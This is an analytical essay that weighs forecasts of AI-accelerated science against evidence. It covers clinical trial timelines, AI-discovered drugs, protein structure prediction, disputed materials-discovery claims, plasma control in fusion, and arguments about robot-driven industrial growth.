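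Doubling a drug's odds of success is plausible. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics linked the target to the disease, as it does for PCSK9. An AI system that was good at choosing targets might improve the odds similarly for diseases where the genetic evidence is less clear.

But neither change shortens the trials. In both examples a new drug takes 11.5 years, which is longer than Amodei's whole window, so his forecast also depends on much faster trials.

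### Why Amodei expects faster trials

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a very large study can distinguish such a small benefit from chance.

The more effective a drug is, the fewer patients are needed to show that it works. If half of the patients with some disease survive for a year, a trial needs about 3,100 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%, by the usual statistical standard. It needs only about 35 to detect a rise to 90%. The leukaemia drug imatinib was nearly that effective. In an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients on the higher doses. American regulators approved the drug in 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it.

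Amodei thinks delays could be cut to about a year per drug. He cites the mRNA COVID vaccines, which he says won approval in nine months and arguably should have won it in two. But those trials finished quickly because so many people were catching COVID. Pfizer's had 170 cases among about 43,000 volunteers within a few months. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to last until some participants would have developed the disease without it, however well the drug works. Small trials also miss rare harms. If 17 people took a drug that killed one patient in 100, there would be an 84% chance that none of them would die from it.

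So the one-year trial is plausible for a highly effective drug against a disease that kills or disables people quickly. It is much less plausible for prevention, which is what Amodei promises for Alzheimer's.

### AlphaFold and designed proteins

AlphaFold, the best-known success of AI in biology, helps mainly with the early stages of drug development. It compares a protein's amino acid sequence with related sequences from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often accompanies a compensating change in the other, so pairs that change together are probably neighbours. A neural network trained on about 170,000 measured structures uses this evidence to predict the position of each atom, and gives a confidence score for each part of the protein. In a 2020 contest on unpublished structures, its typical error was about 0.1 nanometres, less than the length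 of a bond between two carbon atoms.

DeepMind then ran the system on nearly every human protein. It made confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids. Many of the rest are in stretches with no fixed shape.

AlphaFold normally predicts a single shape for each protein, but many proteins switch between shapes as they work. It also does not reliably predict the effect of a single mutation. A later version, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs, but a good fit does not guarantee that a drug binds tightly. A picture of a drug in its target also cannot show whether blocking the target will help a patient, which is what phase 2 trials mainly test.

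Designed proteins have progressed further toward use in patients. In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID vaccine that displays pieces of the virus on a protein particle designed with older software. In 2025 Susana Vázquez Torres, David Baker and colleagues reported that proteins they had designed with RFdiffusion protected mice from lethal doses of snake toxins. Researchers still have to make and test each design. For a protein of 1,000 amino acids, they must order a DNA molecule 3,000 letters long, which costs hundreds of dollars, according to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*. The price per letter fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10, but it has not fallen since 2020.

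### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published the first count of results in 2024, covering companies that had built their research around AI. Since 2015, 75 of these companies' molecules had entered human trials. Of the 24 that had finished phase 1, 21 (88%) had succeeded. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the historical rate as 40% to 65%. Of the ten that had finished phase 2, four had succeeded, which is about normal.

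Ten drugs are too few to show much, since four successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. The phase 1 result is stronger, but AI may not be the only reason for it. The same review cites an objection by Andreas Bender and colleagues that most of these drugs use well-understood biology and chemistry, so they were less likely to cause safety problems anyway.

A fairer test compares similar companies. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes such a comparison for small drug developers. 75% of AI-enabled programmes passed phase 1, well above the rate for similar companies without AI, but the two groups did equally well in phase 2. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a higher phase 2 success rate with AI, 45% against 29%, but the 29% is for the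 whole industry, so the companies may differ in other ways. Both comparisons cover few drugs.

If the phase 1 advantage is real and later stages stay the same, replacing 52% with 75% in the table of stages raises the overall chance of approval from 7.9% to about 11%. That is less than the doubling in the second example, and most of the remaining improvement would have to come from phase 2.

The strongest result in AI drug discovery is for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. According to *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026), the company had a candidate ready for animal safety tests 18 months after identifying the target, instead of the usual three to four years.

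The phase 2a trial, published in 2025, gave 71 patients in China one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, but also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. The uncertainty was large because each group had only 17 or 18 patients. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that a gap this big would appear about 7% or 8% of the time if the drug did nothing. The result justifies a larger trial but doesn't show that the drug works.

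As of 18 November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* listed no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the American regulator, the FDA. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. It beat a placebo in two phase 3 trials, and the FDA is expected to decide on it in early 2027.

Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputable, though journalists will probably call it the first one if it wins approval. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics simulations. Its target was also well known, and a drug against the same target has been sold in the United States since 2022. Approval would show that computation can help design a very good molecule, but it would provide little evidence about whether AI can work out what causes a disease.

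Early in 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used its AI software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis pill, as a possible treatment for COVID. Large trials later showed that it saved lives, and the FDA approved it for hospitalized COVID patients in May 2022. The process took only a little over two years, partly because doctors already knew the drug's side effects.

Many AI-discovered drugs have failed. The developers of DSP-1181, often described as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, dropped it after phase 1. BenevolentAI's eczema drug failed in phase 2a in 2023. Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that a Verge Genomics drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, did not get beyond an early trial. These cases show that AI has not made failure rare, but they don't show that it is doing badly,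 since most drugs fail.

### Who discovered the ART enzymes?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the discovery of a possible new tool for biology, the kind of find that Amodei's argument depends on. Its laboratory had asked Claude to search a vast DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes in 21 hours and chose 20 for a closer look, which would take an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed a series of short repeated DNA sequences, similar to those in CRISPR, in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were next to a gene for a reverse transcriptase and a gene for an unknown protein. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

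Human scientists did the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what ART does. Amodei said it might be a new way to edit genes. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their work, but had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts and had shared key findings with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre worries Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it did not train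 Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them.

NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Anthropic accepts that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claims only to have found the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group found that pattern too, more than a year before. Since Anthropic did not publish its exact prompts, outsiders can't easily check how much guidance Claude had.

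Claude may well have found the pattern independently, because a large search of the right database could reveal it. But if Mestre's dates are right, people found it first. The case would then show that AI can do weeks of expert searching in a day, but not that it finds things people would have missed.

A useful medicine would still be a long way off. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut chosen DNA, which is the discovery that Amodei counts as the hard part. Regulators first approved a treatment that uses it in late 2023, 11 years later. Ten times as many discoveries would eventually produce far more treatments, but patients would see few of them in the first ten years unless the steps after discovery also became much faster.

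### What biologists don't know

McCarty agrees with much of Amodei's essay but thinks it gives too little attention to how poorly biologists understand cells. Hundreds of the roughly 4,400 genes in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, still have unknown functions. If a researcher moves a plant gene into *E. coli*, nobody can reliably predict whether the cell will make a working protein.

One reason is that cells have backups. When scientists deleted an important gene, Akt1, in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth, but the rest seemed entirely normal. Another reason is that most instruments record a cell at a single moment, often by destroying it, so researchers have few records of how the same cell changes.

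Data about causes are especially scarce. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, and hospitals have millions of records of this pattern. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL by 72% in a trial of about 15,000 people, but the company stopped the trial in 2006 because more patients were dying on the drug than without it. A superintelligent analyst with only the hospital records would have seen the same correlation. To learn what a medical intervention does, researchers have to test it or study people in whom a genetic variant has already made the same change.

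Animal tests are a poor substitute for human trials. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* follows 1,257 studies that tested treatments for sudden injuries in rodents. About 20% led to human trials. Of the 83 drugs whose outcomes the reviewers could establish, three won approval as new drugs for the injury in question, and another four did so with some qualification.

### Surrogates, better trials and virtual cells

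People who share Amodei's optimism have several answers. One is that doctors can use a surrogate, a measurement that changes early and predicts what will happen to the patient later. Cholesterol, for example, can fall within weeks, while a heart attack may be years away. The FDA approved the PCSK9 drugs because they lowered cholesterol, and a trial of 27,564 patients confirmed two years later that one of them prevented heart attacks and strokes.

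Measurements of this kind can also show early whether a drug is having its intended effect in the body. *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials* attributes a rise in Pfizer's phase 2 success rate from 19% to 53% to them. That is about the improvement in the second worked example, and it was achieved without superintelligence. But this is a before-and-after comparison at a single company that also changed how it chose drugs, so the measurements can't explain the whole increase.

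Surrogate measures can mislead even when the evidence for them looks strong. Geneticists had long linked heart disease to lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol. Novartis's drug pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), but in September 2026 the company said the drug had not reduced heart attacks and strokes in a large trial, according to KSL. Approving pelacarsen because it lowers lipoprotein(a) would have saved years but given patients a drug without the benefit they wanted.

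Trials themselves could be faster. In a platform trial, doctors test several drugs for one disease at the same hospitals and compare them with a shared placebo group. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* describes one for ALS that combines phases 2 and 3 and takes about 37 months per drug, while separate trials typically take 6.7 years. This saves more than three and a half years, nearly as much as instant drug discovery would, and requires only better organisation. The first five drugs in the ALS trial all missed its main goal, so the faster design helped doctors identify failures sooner but did not give patients a cure.

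AI companies also try to predict a trial's outcome before it starts. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, gave Reuters its forecasts for several important trials in advance and was right in five of the first six. It correctly predicted that a muscular dystrophy drug popular with investors would fail, but wrongly predicted that pelacarsen would succeed. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time, so the record is promising but short.

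Other models have more data behind them. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes one that would rank a drug that won approval above one that didn't about 80% of the time. Its most useful inputs include results from earlier trials and the company's record. The model could help an investor, but its predictions do not require an understanding of the disease.

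The most ambitious answer is to replace many experiments with a virtual cell, a computer model that accurately simulates a living one. More than a hundred scientists, at the Arc Institute and elsewhere, are working on this, and McCarty hopes to see one in his lifetime. He argues that scientists will first need to do many more experiments on real cells. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested several large AI models on one part of the problem, predicting how a cell responds when researchers change the activity of particular genes. None did better than very simple formulas. Newer models may do better, especially as laboratories collect data for this purpose.

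Some commenters on the forum LessWrong think Amodei's essay is too cautious. One argues that human-like robots alone would speed up experiments at least tenfold. Robots would help with manual work such as inserting DNA into cells, which can take a week, but human cells would still divide only about once a day. Robots can also miss things that nobody told them to look for. The biologist Sam Rodriques, whom McCarty quotes, had a project that kept failing for six months because a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket.

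### Doubling the human lifespan

Amodei's boldest medical prediction is that people could live to about 150. In a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*, he writes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling would be "on trend" for a compressed twenty-first century. He adds that some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. At Davos in 2025, he said that if doubling the human lifespan would take 100 years of ordinary biology, AI might do it in five to ten, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

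The trend is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Amodei acknowledges, most of the increase came from preventing deaths in childhood. A child who survives an infection may live another 70 years, while an 80-year-old who survives cancer will probably die of something else fairly soon. Demographers have estimated that curing every cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy.

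An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. If medicine halved the risk at every age, a person of 68 would face the risk that a person of 60 faces now, and people would live about eight years longer. To add 75 years in this way, medicine would have to cut the risk at every age by a factor of 2^(75/8), or about 660. Even if all of Amodei's predictions about particular diseases came true, the human lifespan would probably not reach 150.

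Slowing ageing itself would extend life far more. If the risk of death doubled every 16 years from the age of 30, the most common age at death would rise from about 85 to about 125. No known law of nature forbids this, and the turtles suggest that bodies can last longer than ours do. But no existing treatment slows human ageing by nearly that much.

Drugs that work in rats may not help people. Eating less greatly extends the lives of many laboratory rodents, so two American research groups began testing it on rhesus monkeys in the late 1980s. One group reported fewer deaths from age-related diseases among the monkeys that ate less. The other reported in 2012, after more than 20 years, that eating less had not made its monkeys live longer. The groups used different diets, which may explain the disagreement, but testing that explanation would take another 20 years.

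Human trials are harder still. The planned TAME trial would give the diabetes drug metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and follow them for six years, to see whether the drug delays diseases of old age in general. Its organisers spent years looking for money. A faster trial would need a measurement that can stand in for ageing. Researchers can already estimate a person's age from chemical marks on their DNA, usually to within a few years, but they don't know whether a drug that makes those marks look younger will also delay death. The obvious way to find out is to run a long trial.

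Amodei agrees that ageing research needs quicker feedback and hopes that AI will find better measures. He also suggests that a lifespan of 150 years might give most people now alive enough time for further advances to keep extending their lives, though he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

A trial could quickly show that a drug greatly reduces old people's risk of death. About 5% of 80-year-olds die within a year. In a trial of 2,000 of them, about 50 of the 1,000 people on placebo would die in the first year, compared with about 25 of the 1,000 on a drug that halved their risk, and chance would rarely produce such a gap. If the effect lasted, the drug would add about eight years of life. A one-year trial could not show that a 40-year-old who takes the drug will live to 150.

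## New materials and fusion power

AI might speed up materials science more than it speeds up medicine, because new materials don't need years of trials on patients. Chemists can often make a small sample within days. But most candidate materials fail between the first calculation and a product.

| Step | What AI does | How candidates fail |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a structure | Alters known crystals or generates new ones | The crystal is already known, or needs elements nobody can use |
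| Calculate its stability | Replaces most of the slow quantum calculations | Some other combination of the same atoms has lower energy |
| Make it | Suggests recipes, which robots can carry out | The ingredients turn into something else |
| Confirm what was made | Reads X-ray measurements | The sample is a known compound that looks almost the same |
| Measure its properties | Predicts them and chooses the next test | It is too weak, too brittle or breaks down in use |
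| Manufacture it | Helps to tune the process | It costs too much, or large pieces have too many defects |

AI has made the first two steps very cheap, which has produced far more candidates than laboratories have tried to make.

### What "stable" means

The largest set of candidates came from GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that Merchant, Batzner and colleagues describe in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023). GNoME generated more than a billion possibilities by swapping some of the elements in known crystals for others. A neural network estimated the energy of each one, and the researchers checked the most promising with density functional theory, the standard approximate quantum method. They then added the results to the network's training data. Over six rounds, the share of checked candidates found to be stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80%.

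"Stable" here means that the atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into other known substances. Suppose elements A and B form a compound AB with an energy of −200 units per atom, compared with zero for the pure elements. A proposed crystal A₃B could separate into one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, which would average −100 per atom. At −90, A₃B would tend to separate, while at −110 it counts as stable. But if someone later finds a compound A₂B at −160, a mixture of A₂B and pure A would average −120, and A₃B at −110 would no longer count as stable.

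GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable when compared with materials in earlier databases. Only 381,000 remained stable when the new structures were also compared with one another. Other researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's stable crystals. This shows that the method can find real compounds, but not how often it does, because nobody knows how many of the rest could be made.

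The calculation also describes crystals at absolute zero, but chemists make them in furnaces. Terbium and samarium atoms, for example, are so alike that at high temperatures they would almost certainly mix at random over the same positions in a crystal. The calculation places each element in its own positions, and the result looks like a new, ordered compound. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found this problem throughout the database. They matched all ten entries they picked at random to known structures, usually after ignoring such artificial order. More than 41,000 entries, about 11%, contain highly radioactive elements such as plutonium or actinium, which is so scarce that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it.

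Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They still welcomed the idea of a bigger catalogue, because they thought most breakthroughs in materials come from finding new uses for known compounds. Merchant and colleagues looked for possible uses and identified 528 crystals that might conduct lithium ions well enough for solid-state batteries. These crystals are candidates for the fifth step, but most have not been through the third.

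### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

On the day the GNoME paper came out, *Nature* also published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, which describes the A-Lab in Berkeley. A model trained on published recipes suggests which powders to combine. Robots mix and heat them, and an X-ray machine measures the result. If the target compound hasn't formed, the software tries another recipe. The paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

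The fourth step was the difficult one. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, which gives a pattern of peaks. An ordered crystal and a disordered version of it have nearly the same pattern, though the ordered one may have a few extra peaks, often faint. A program that checks only for a good match to its target can easily confuse the two.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed the A-Lab's products and concluded that none was new and that about two thirds were probably known disordered compounds. They admired the robots, but thought that automatic analysis of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable. A later computer search, in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, found close matches among known crystals for all 43 of the A-Lab's products, including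 two made with human help.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in *Author Correction* in 2026 after reanalysing the patterns by hand. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data. Of the remaining 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The correction changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials".

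The correction doesn't fully answer the critics, because it still counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. But it was an achievement in automation to make 36 of 57 targets in 17 days, with robots doing the work and software revising the recipes. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) takes a similar view of the record. The original claim that the laboratory had discovered dozens of materials has not held up.

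### Asking for a property

GNoME produces a catalogue for people to search, whereas Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals to fit a request, such as a certain magnetic strength. MatterGen is a diffusion model, like many image generators. Its developers scrambled known crystals step by step and trained it to undo the scrambling. It can then turn a random arrangement of atoms into a plausible crystal while steering towards the requested property.

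*A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% of the structures generated by its model, MatterGen, came within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of stability, but only 3% were stable by the stricter standard used for GNoME. The team also asked MatterGen for crystals with particular values of bulk modulus, a measure of how hard a material is to compress. It generated 8,192 candidates for each value. The team filtered them down to 75, tried to make four, and succeeded with one, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. Its bulk modulus measured 169 gigapascals, within 20% of the 200 requested.

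The sample was disordered, and Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that it was not new either. Chemists had described a tantalum-chromium oxide with the same structure in 1971, and it was in MatterGen's reference data. The sample contains the same metals in different proportions, and his analysis found it closer to the old compound than to the predicted one. The old compound is also harder to compress, at 181 gigapascals. Chemists disagree about when a new proportion makes a new material, but this sample is weak evidence that materials can be designed on request. The stiffness prediction was roughly right, which is some evidence for that part of the method.

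### Testing 34 predictions

The most informative test so far is *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, November 2026). The University of Florida group tested 34 compounds that three public databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, then heated some samples for a week at 1,000 °C.

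Only eight compounds formed in the predicted structure or a close alternative, and chemists had already reported three of those. By the group's strictest standard, three of the 34 were new materials. Ten others came out disordered or possibly disordered, and eleven separated into a mixture of other substances. Of the 31 compounds that appear in more than one of the databases, 14 are listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

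Filters that take little computation would have helped a lot. Eleven of the compounds were below the stability limit in one database, had been rated unlikely to be disordered by a model, and had atoms that would not drift out of position when they vibrated. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. But the group arrived at these filters after seeing the results, so the filters may do worse on a new list. Some of the compounds that didn't form might also do so by a gentler method than melting.

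Human judgement about where to look seems to matter too. In 2015 Romain Gautier and colleagues predicted compounds within a single chemical family that chemists understood well, and made 15 of the 16 they attempted. Di Gianluca and colleagues mention another group that tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides in a less familiar area of chemistry and made none.

### A result that people wanted to believe

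In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper that seemed to show all this working in industry. It described an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, he claimed that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. *Nature* covered the paper, and the MIT economist David Autor told the *Wall Street Journal* that he was "floored".

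Autor and his colleague Daron Acemoglu, whom the paper thanks in a footnote, later took doubts about the paper to MIT. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Privacy law kept the university from publishing details of its review. By then, many other researchers had cited the paper.

The paper had not been peer reviewed, and it gave exact figures on a question with almost no other evidence. It should no longer count as evidence for either side, because bad data can't show whether AI helps materials researchers. The 44% figure is still worth recognising because older articles and forecasts may rely on it.

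### What autonomous laboratories can and cannot supply

At the A-Lab's original pace, one such laboratory would need about 310 years to try to make all 381,000 of GNoME's crystals, and a hundred would need about three. The task is therefore limited more by money than by physical possibility, and sensible filters would rule out most of the crystals first. But the laboratories would produce only small amounts of powder, and someone would still have to find out what each powder was useful for.

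Autonomous laboratories may be most useful for collecting data that people find too tedious to collect. Chemists rarely publish failed reactions, so models learn recipes almost entirely from successes. *The Precursor Genome* describes 1,035 reactions that the A-Lab ran on its own, one for every possible pair of 46 ingredients. Each has a full record of temperatures, masses and products. These data are probably more valuable for the next generation of models than 41 new materials, though much less exciting.

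Progress is harder where the work needs very high temperatures or many stages, according to *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026). Few cost figures are public, but investors expect the laboratories to be expensive. Periodic Labs, a start-up that wants AI systems to run physics and chemistry experiments, raised $300 million in 2025 before it had a product. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), some of its own researchers, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, warn that without more equipment and money for testing, AI will only "shift the backlog to the laboratory bench".

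The last step can take the longest. In 1987 physicists discovered YBCO, a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. It was brittle, and current passed poorly between its crystal grains. Engineers eventually learned to grow thin, well-aligned layers of such ceramics on flexible metal tape, and to make the tape by the kilometre. In 2021, 34 years after the discovery, the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) and MIT used 267 kilometres of this tape in a magnet that reached 20 tesla, strong enough for a compact fusion machine. Better models might have shortened the search for a good manufacturing process, but a better list of candidate crystals would not have.

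### Where AI has helped fusion

Most fusion projects aim to combine deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium and a neutron. The fuel has to reach more than 100 million degrees, at which it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Such fusion is clearly physically possible. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, although the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. A machine-learning model had predicted a 74% chance of success.

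The leading design for a fusion power station is the tokamak, which uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma in a ring. The plasma is always liable to escape, and controlling it is a fast, repetitive problem of the kind AI handles well.

In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network had controlled all 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne, adjusting their voltages 10,000 times a second. The network had learned by trial and error in a simulator, and then worked on the real machine without further training. It held the plasma in several shapes that engineers asked for, including two separate plasmas at once. Engineers could already control the usual shapes, but they had to design a new set of controllers for each one.

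Controlling the plasma's shape doesn't prevent every instability. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and rejoin in the wrong places, heat leaks out, and the plasma may collapse. Jaemin Seo, Egemen Kolemen and colleagues trained a model on earlier experiments at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to predict these instabilities up to 300 milliseconds ahead. In experiments published in 2024, a controller used the predictions to change the heating power and the plasma's shape before an instability began. The same year, another team that included Kolemen used machine learning to suppress bursts of energy from the plasma's edge at DIII-D and at KSTAR in South Korea. Machine learning reduced the time for a calculation from tens of seconds to milliseconds, fast enough to use while the plasma was running.

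These experiments lasted seconds, on machines that make no electricity. The tearing model was also trained on data from many plasmas that had become unstable on the same tokamak. A new power station would start without such data, and its operators could not let the plasma collapse hundreds of times to collect it, because a collapse in a large machine can damage the walls. The missing data will have to come from simulators.

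CFS is trying this with SPARC, a tokamak it is building in Massachusetts to produce more fusion power than it takes to heat the plasma. In October 2025 it announced a partnership with Google DeepMind, which is using its fast plasma simulator, TORAX, to look for good ways to run SPARC once it starts. The partners also hope to train controllers that spread the escaping heat more evenly over the walls. In January 2026 CFS said it would build a detailed computer model of SPARC with Nvidia and Siemens. SPARC's first plasma will show how accurate the simulations are. When these projects began, it was planned for 2027.

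### What better control leaves unsolved

About 80% of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion leaves the plasma in fast neutrons, which magnets cannot steer. Within a few years of full-power operation, they would knock each atom in the innermost steel out of place dozens of times. They also create helium inside the metal, which can make it brittle. Existing fission reactors can test steel, but most of their neutrons are slower and produce less helium. A dedicated neutron source, IFMIF-DONES, is under construction in Spain and should start in the 2030s. Its designers expect it to displace each atom in small samples roughly 10 to 20 times a year. AI could suggest better alloys to test there, but a test of 50 displacements per atom would still take two and a half to five years, no matter how well the results were analyzed.

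Tritium supply is the next difficulty, because tritium decays with a half-life of 12.3 years and almost none occurs in nature. A station that produced 1,000 megawatts of fusion power for a year would burn about 56 kilograms, while the world's civilian stock is around 25 kilograms. Each station therefore has to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium atom and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons escape or hit something else, so designers add beryllium or lead, which release extra neutrons when struck. In calculations, this produces enough tritium to replace what is burned, but nobody has run a complete system that breeds, extracts and reuses its own fuel.

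The exhaust can also damage the walls. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, has parts that must withstand about 10 megawatts per square metre, roughly a sixth of the heat flux at the sun's surface. Parts in a power station would have to withstand such heat for months at a time. AI can contribute more directly here, because a good controller can keep the heat from concentrating on one spot.

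### If every design question were answered today

If an AI system produced a complete and correct design for a fusion power station in December 2026, the builders would still need a site, a licence and a large order of superconducting tape. CFS began work on SPARC's site in 2021 and planned to take six years to reach first plasma, even though SPARC has no turbine and no system for breeding tritium. If permits and orders took two years, construction six and testing one, the station would first produce electricity at the end of 2035. This estimate is rough, and fairly optimistic for a first station of its kind.

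Even a perfect design would not beat CFS's own target, which is to have its first power station, a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia called ARC, running in the early 2030s. Helion, which is developing a different kind of machine and has Sam Altman among its investors, promised in 2023 to supply Microsoft with power from 2028. A perfect design would save more time on government plans, about five years on Britain's, which aims for 2040, and 15 or more on the European one, which depends on results from ITER. ITER is not due to use deuterium and tritium until 2039. Most of the time saved would come from skipping intermediate machines built to find out what works. The companies already assume in their schedules that their next machines will succeed, so a perfect design would mostly make their promised dates more believable.

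Nobody could produce such a design by reasoning alone, because it depends on how steel behaves after years of bombardment by fast neutrons. The early concept for ARC gets around this by making the inner vessel easy to replace every year or two. That allows an earlier start but takes the station out of service more often, which raises the price of its electricity. For example, a 400-megawatt station that cost $5 billion and had to earn 8% of that each year would need to charge about $143 per megawatt-hour to cover construction alone if it ran 80% of the time, and $228 if it ran half the time. American wholesale electricity often sells for around $50 per megawatt-hour.

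AI could lower the construction cost through simpler designs and better factories, and buyers such as data centres may pay extra for steady power. Even then, supplying a tenth of the electricity the world now uses would take about 1,100 stations of ARC's size. If the first opened at the end of 2035 and the number doubled every three years, there would be 1,100 by about 2066.

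## Robot-built industry and explosive growth

If the number of fusion power stations doubled every three years, as in the estimate above, builders would need roughly twice as many welders, electricians and crane drivers each time. Some researchers think AI will remove this need for more human workers. They argue that once AI can do the thinking and robots can do the physical work, industry can manufacture its own workers, and its output could double in a year or less. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

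Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, describe three stages in *The industrial explosion* (2025). First, AI systems direct human workers, so someone with no training could wire a factory by following instructions through an earpiece. Then robots replace the workers, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot factories using existing physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. In the last stage, a form of molecular manufacturing doubles in days or weeks. Most of the economic argument is about the second stage, which in principle needs only existing kinds of machines and AI good enough to run them.

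### What would have to double

The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build robots since 2001, in a factory that can run for up to 30 days without supervision. But FANUC buys steel, chips and electricity from companies that employ people. To expand without human labour, an industry would also have to automate its suppliers and their suppliers.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, traces these supply chains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from each of the others.

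Ore is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so it can become much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy by much. Declining ore quality matters most for copper. Miners dug ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and dig about 0.5% now. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would have to use ore with about 0.15% copper, and each tonne of copper would then take about three times as much equipment to produce. Aluminium, which is abundant, could replace copper in most wiring. Oil would run short sooner, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of what is left.

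A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's essay objects that energy limits how fast a solar-powered factory can copy itself. A modern solar panel takes roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it. If all the energy from the panels goes into making more panels, their number doubles in about eight months. If only half does, doubling takes about 17 months. Binder finds that, at present costs, an economy without fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one.

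Power equipment takes much longer to get today. In 2025 some buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of up to seven years, and large transformers took more than two. Most of that time is spent in a queue, which manufacturers could shorten by expanding, but they have been wary of building plants that might stand idle after a boom.

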